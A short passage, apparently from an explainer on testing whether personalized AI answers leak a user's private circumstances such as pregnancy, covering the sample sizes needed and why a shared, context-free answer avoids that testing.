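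The test would have to be large. With 1,000 users in each group, the margin of error on the advantage can be about 0.04 in either direction, which is too wide to rule out a small leak. Reducing the margin to 0.01 could take about 19,000 users in each group. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need to see no false positives among about 3,000 users who are not pregnant.

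Even if observers in a large test fail to infer a user's circumstances from the answers, a better observer might succeed. The shared answer doesn't depend on such a test, because engineers can verify that the model writing it never receives the private context and that every user gets the same text. For the other designs, developers would have to repeat the test after each update, even one that seems unrelated to privacy.
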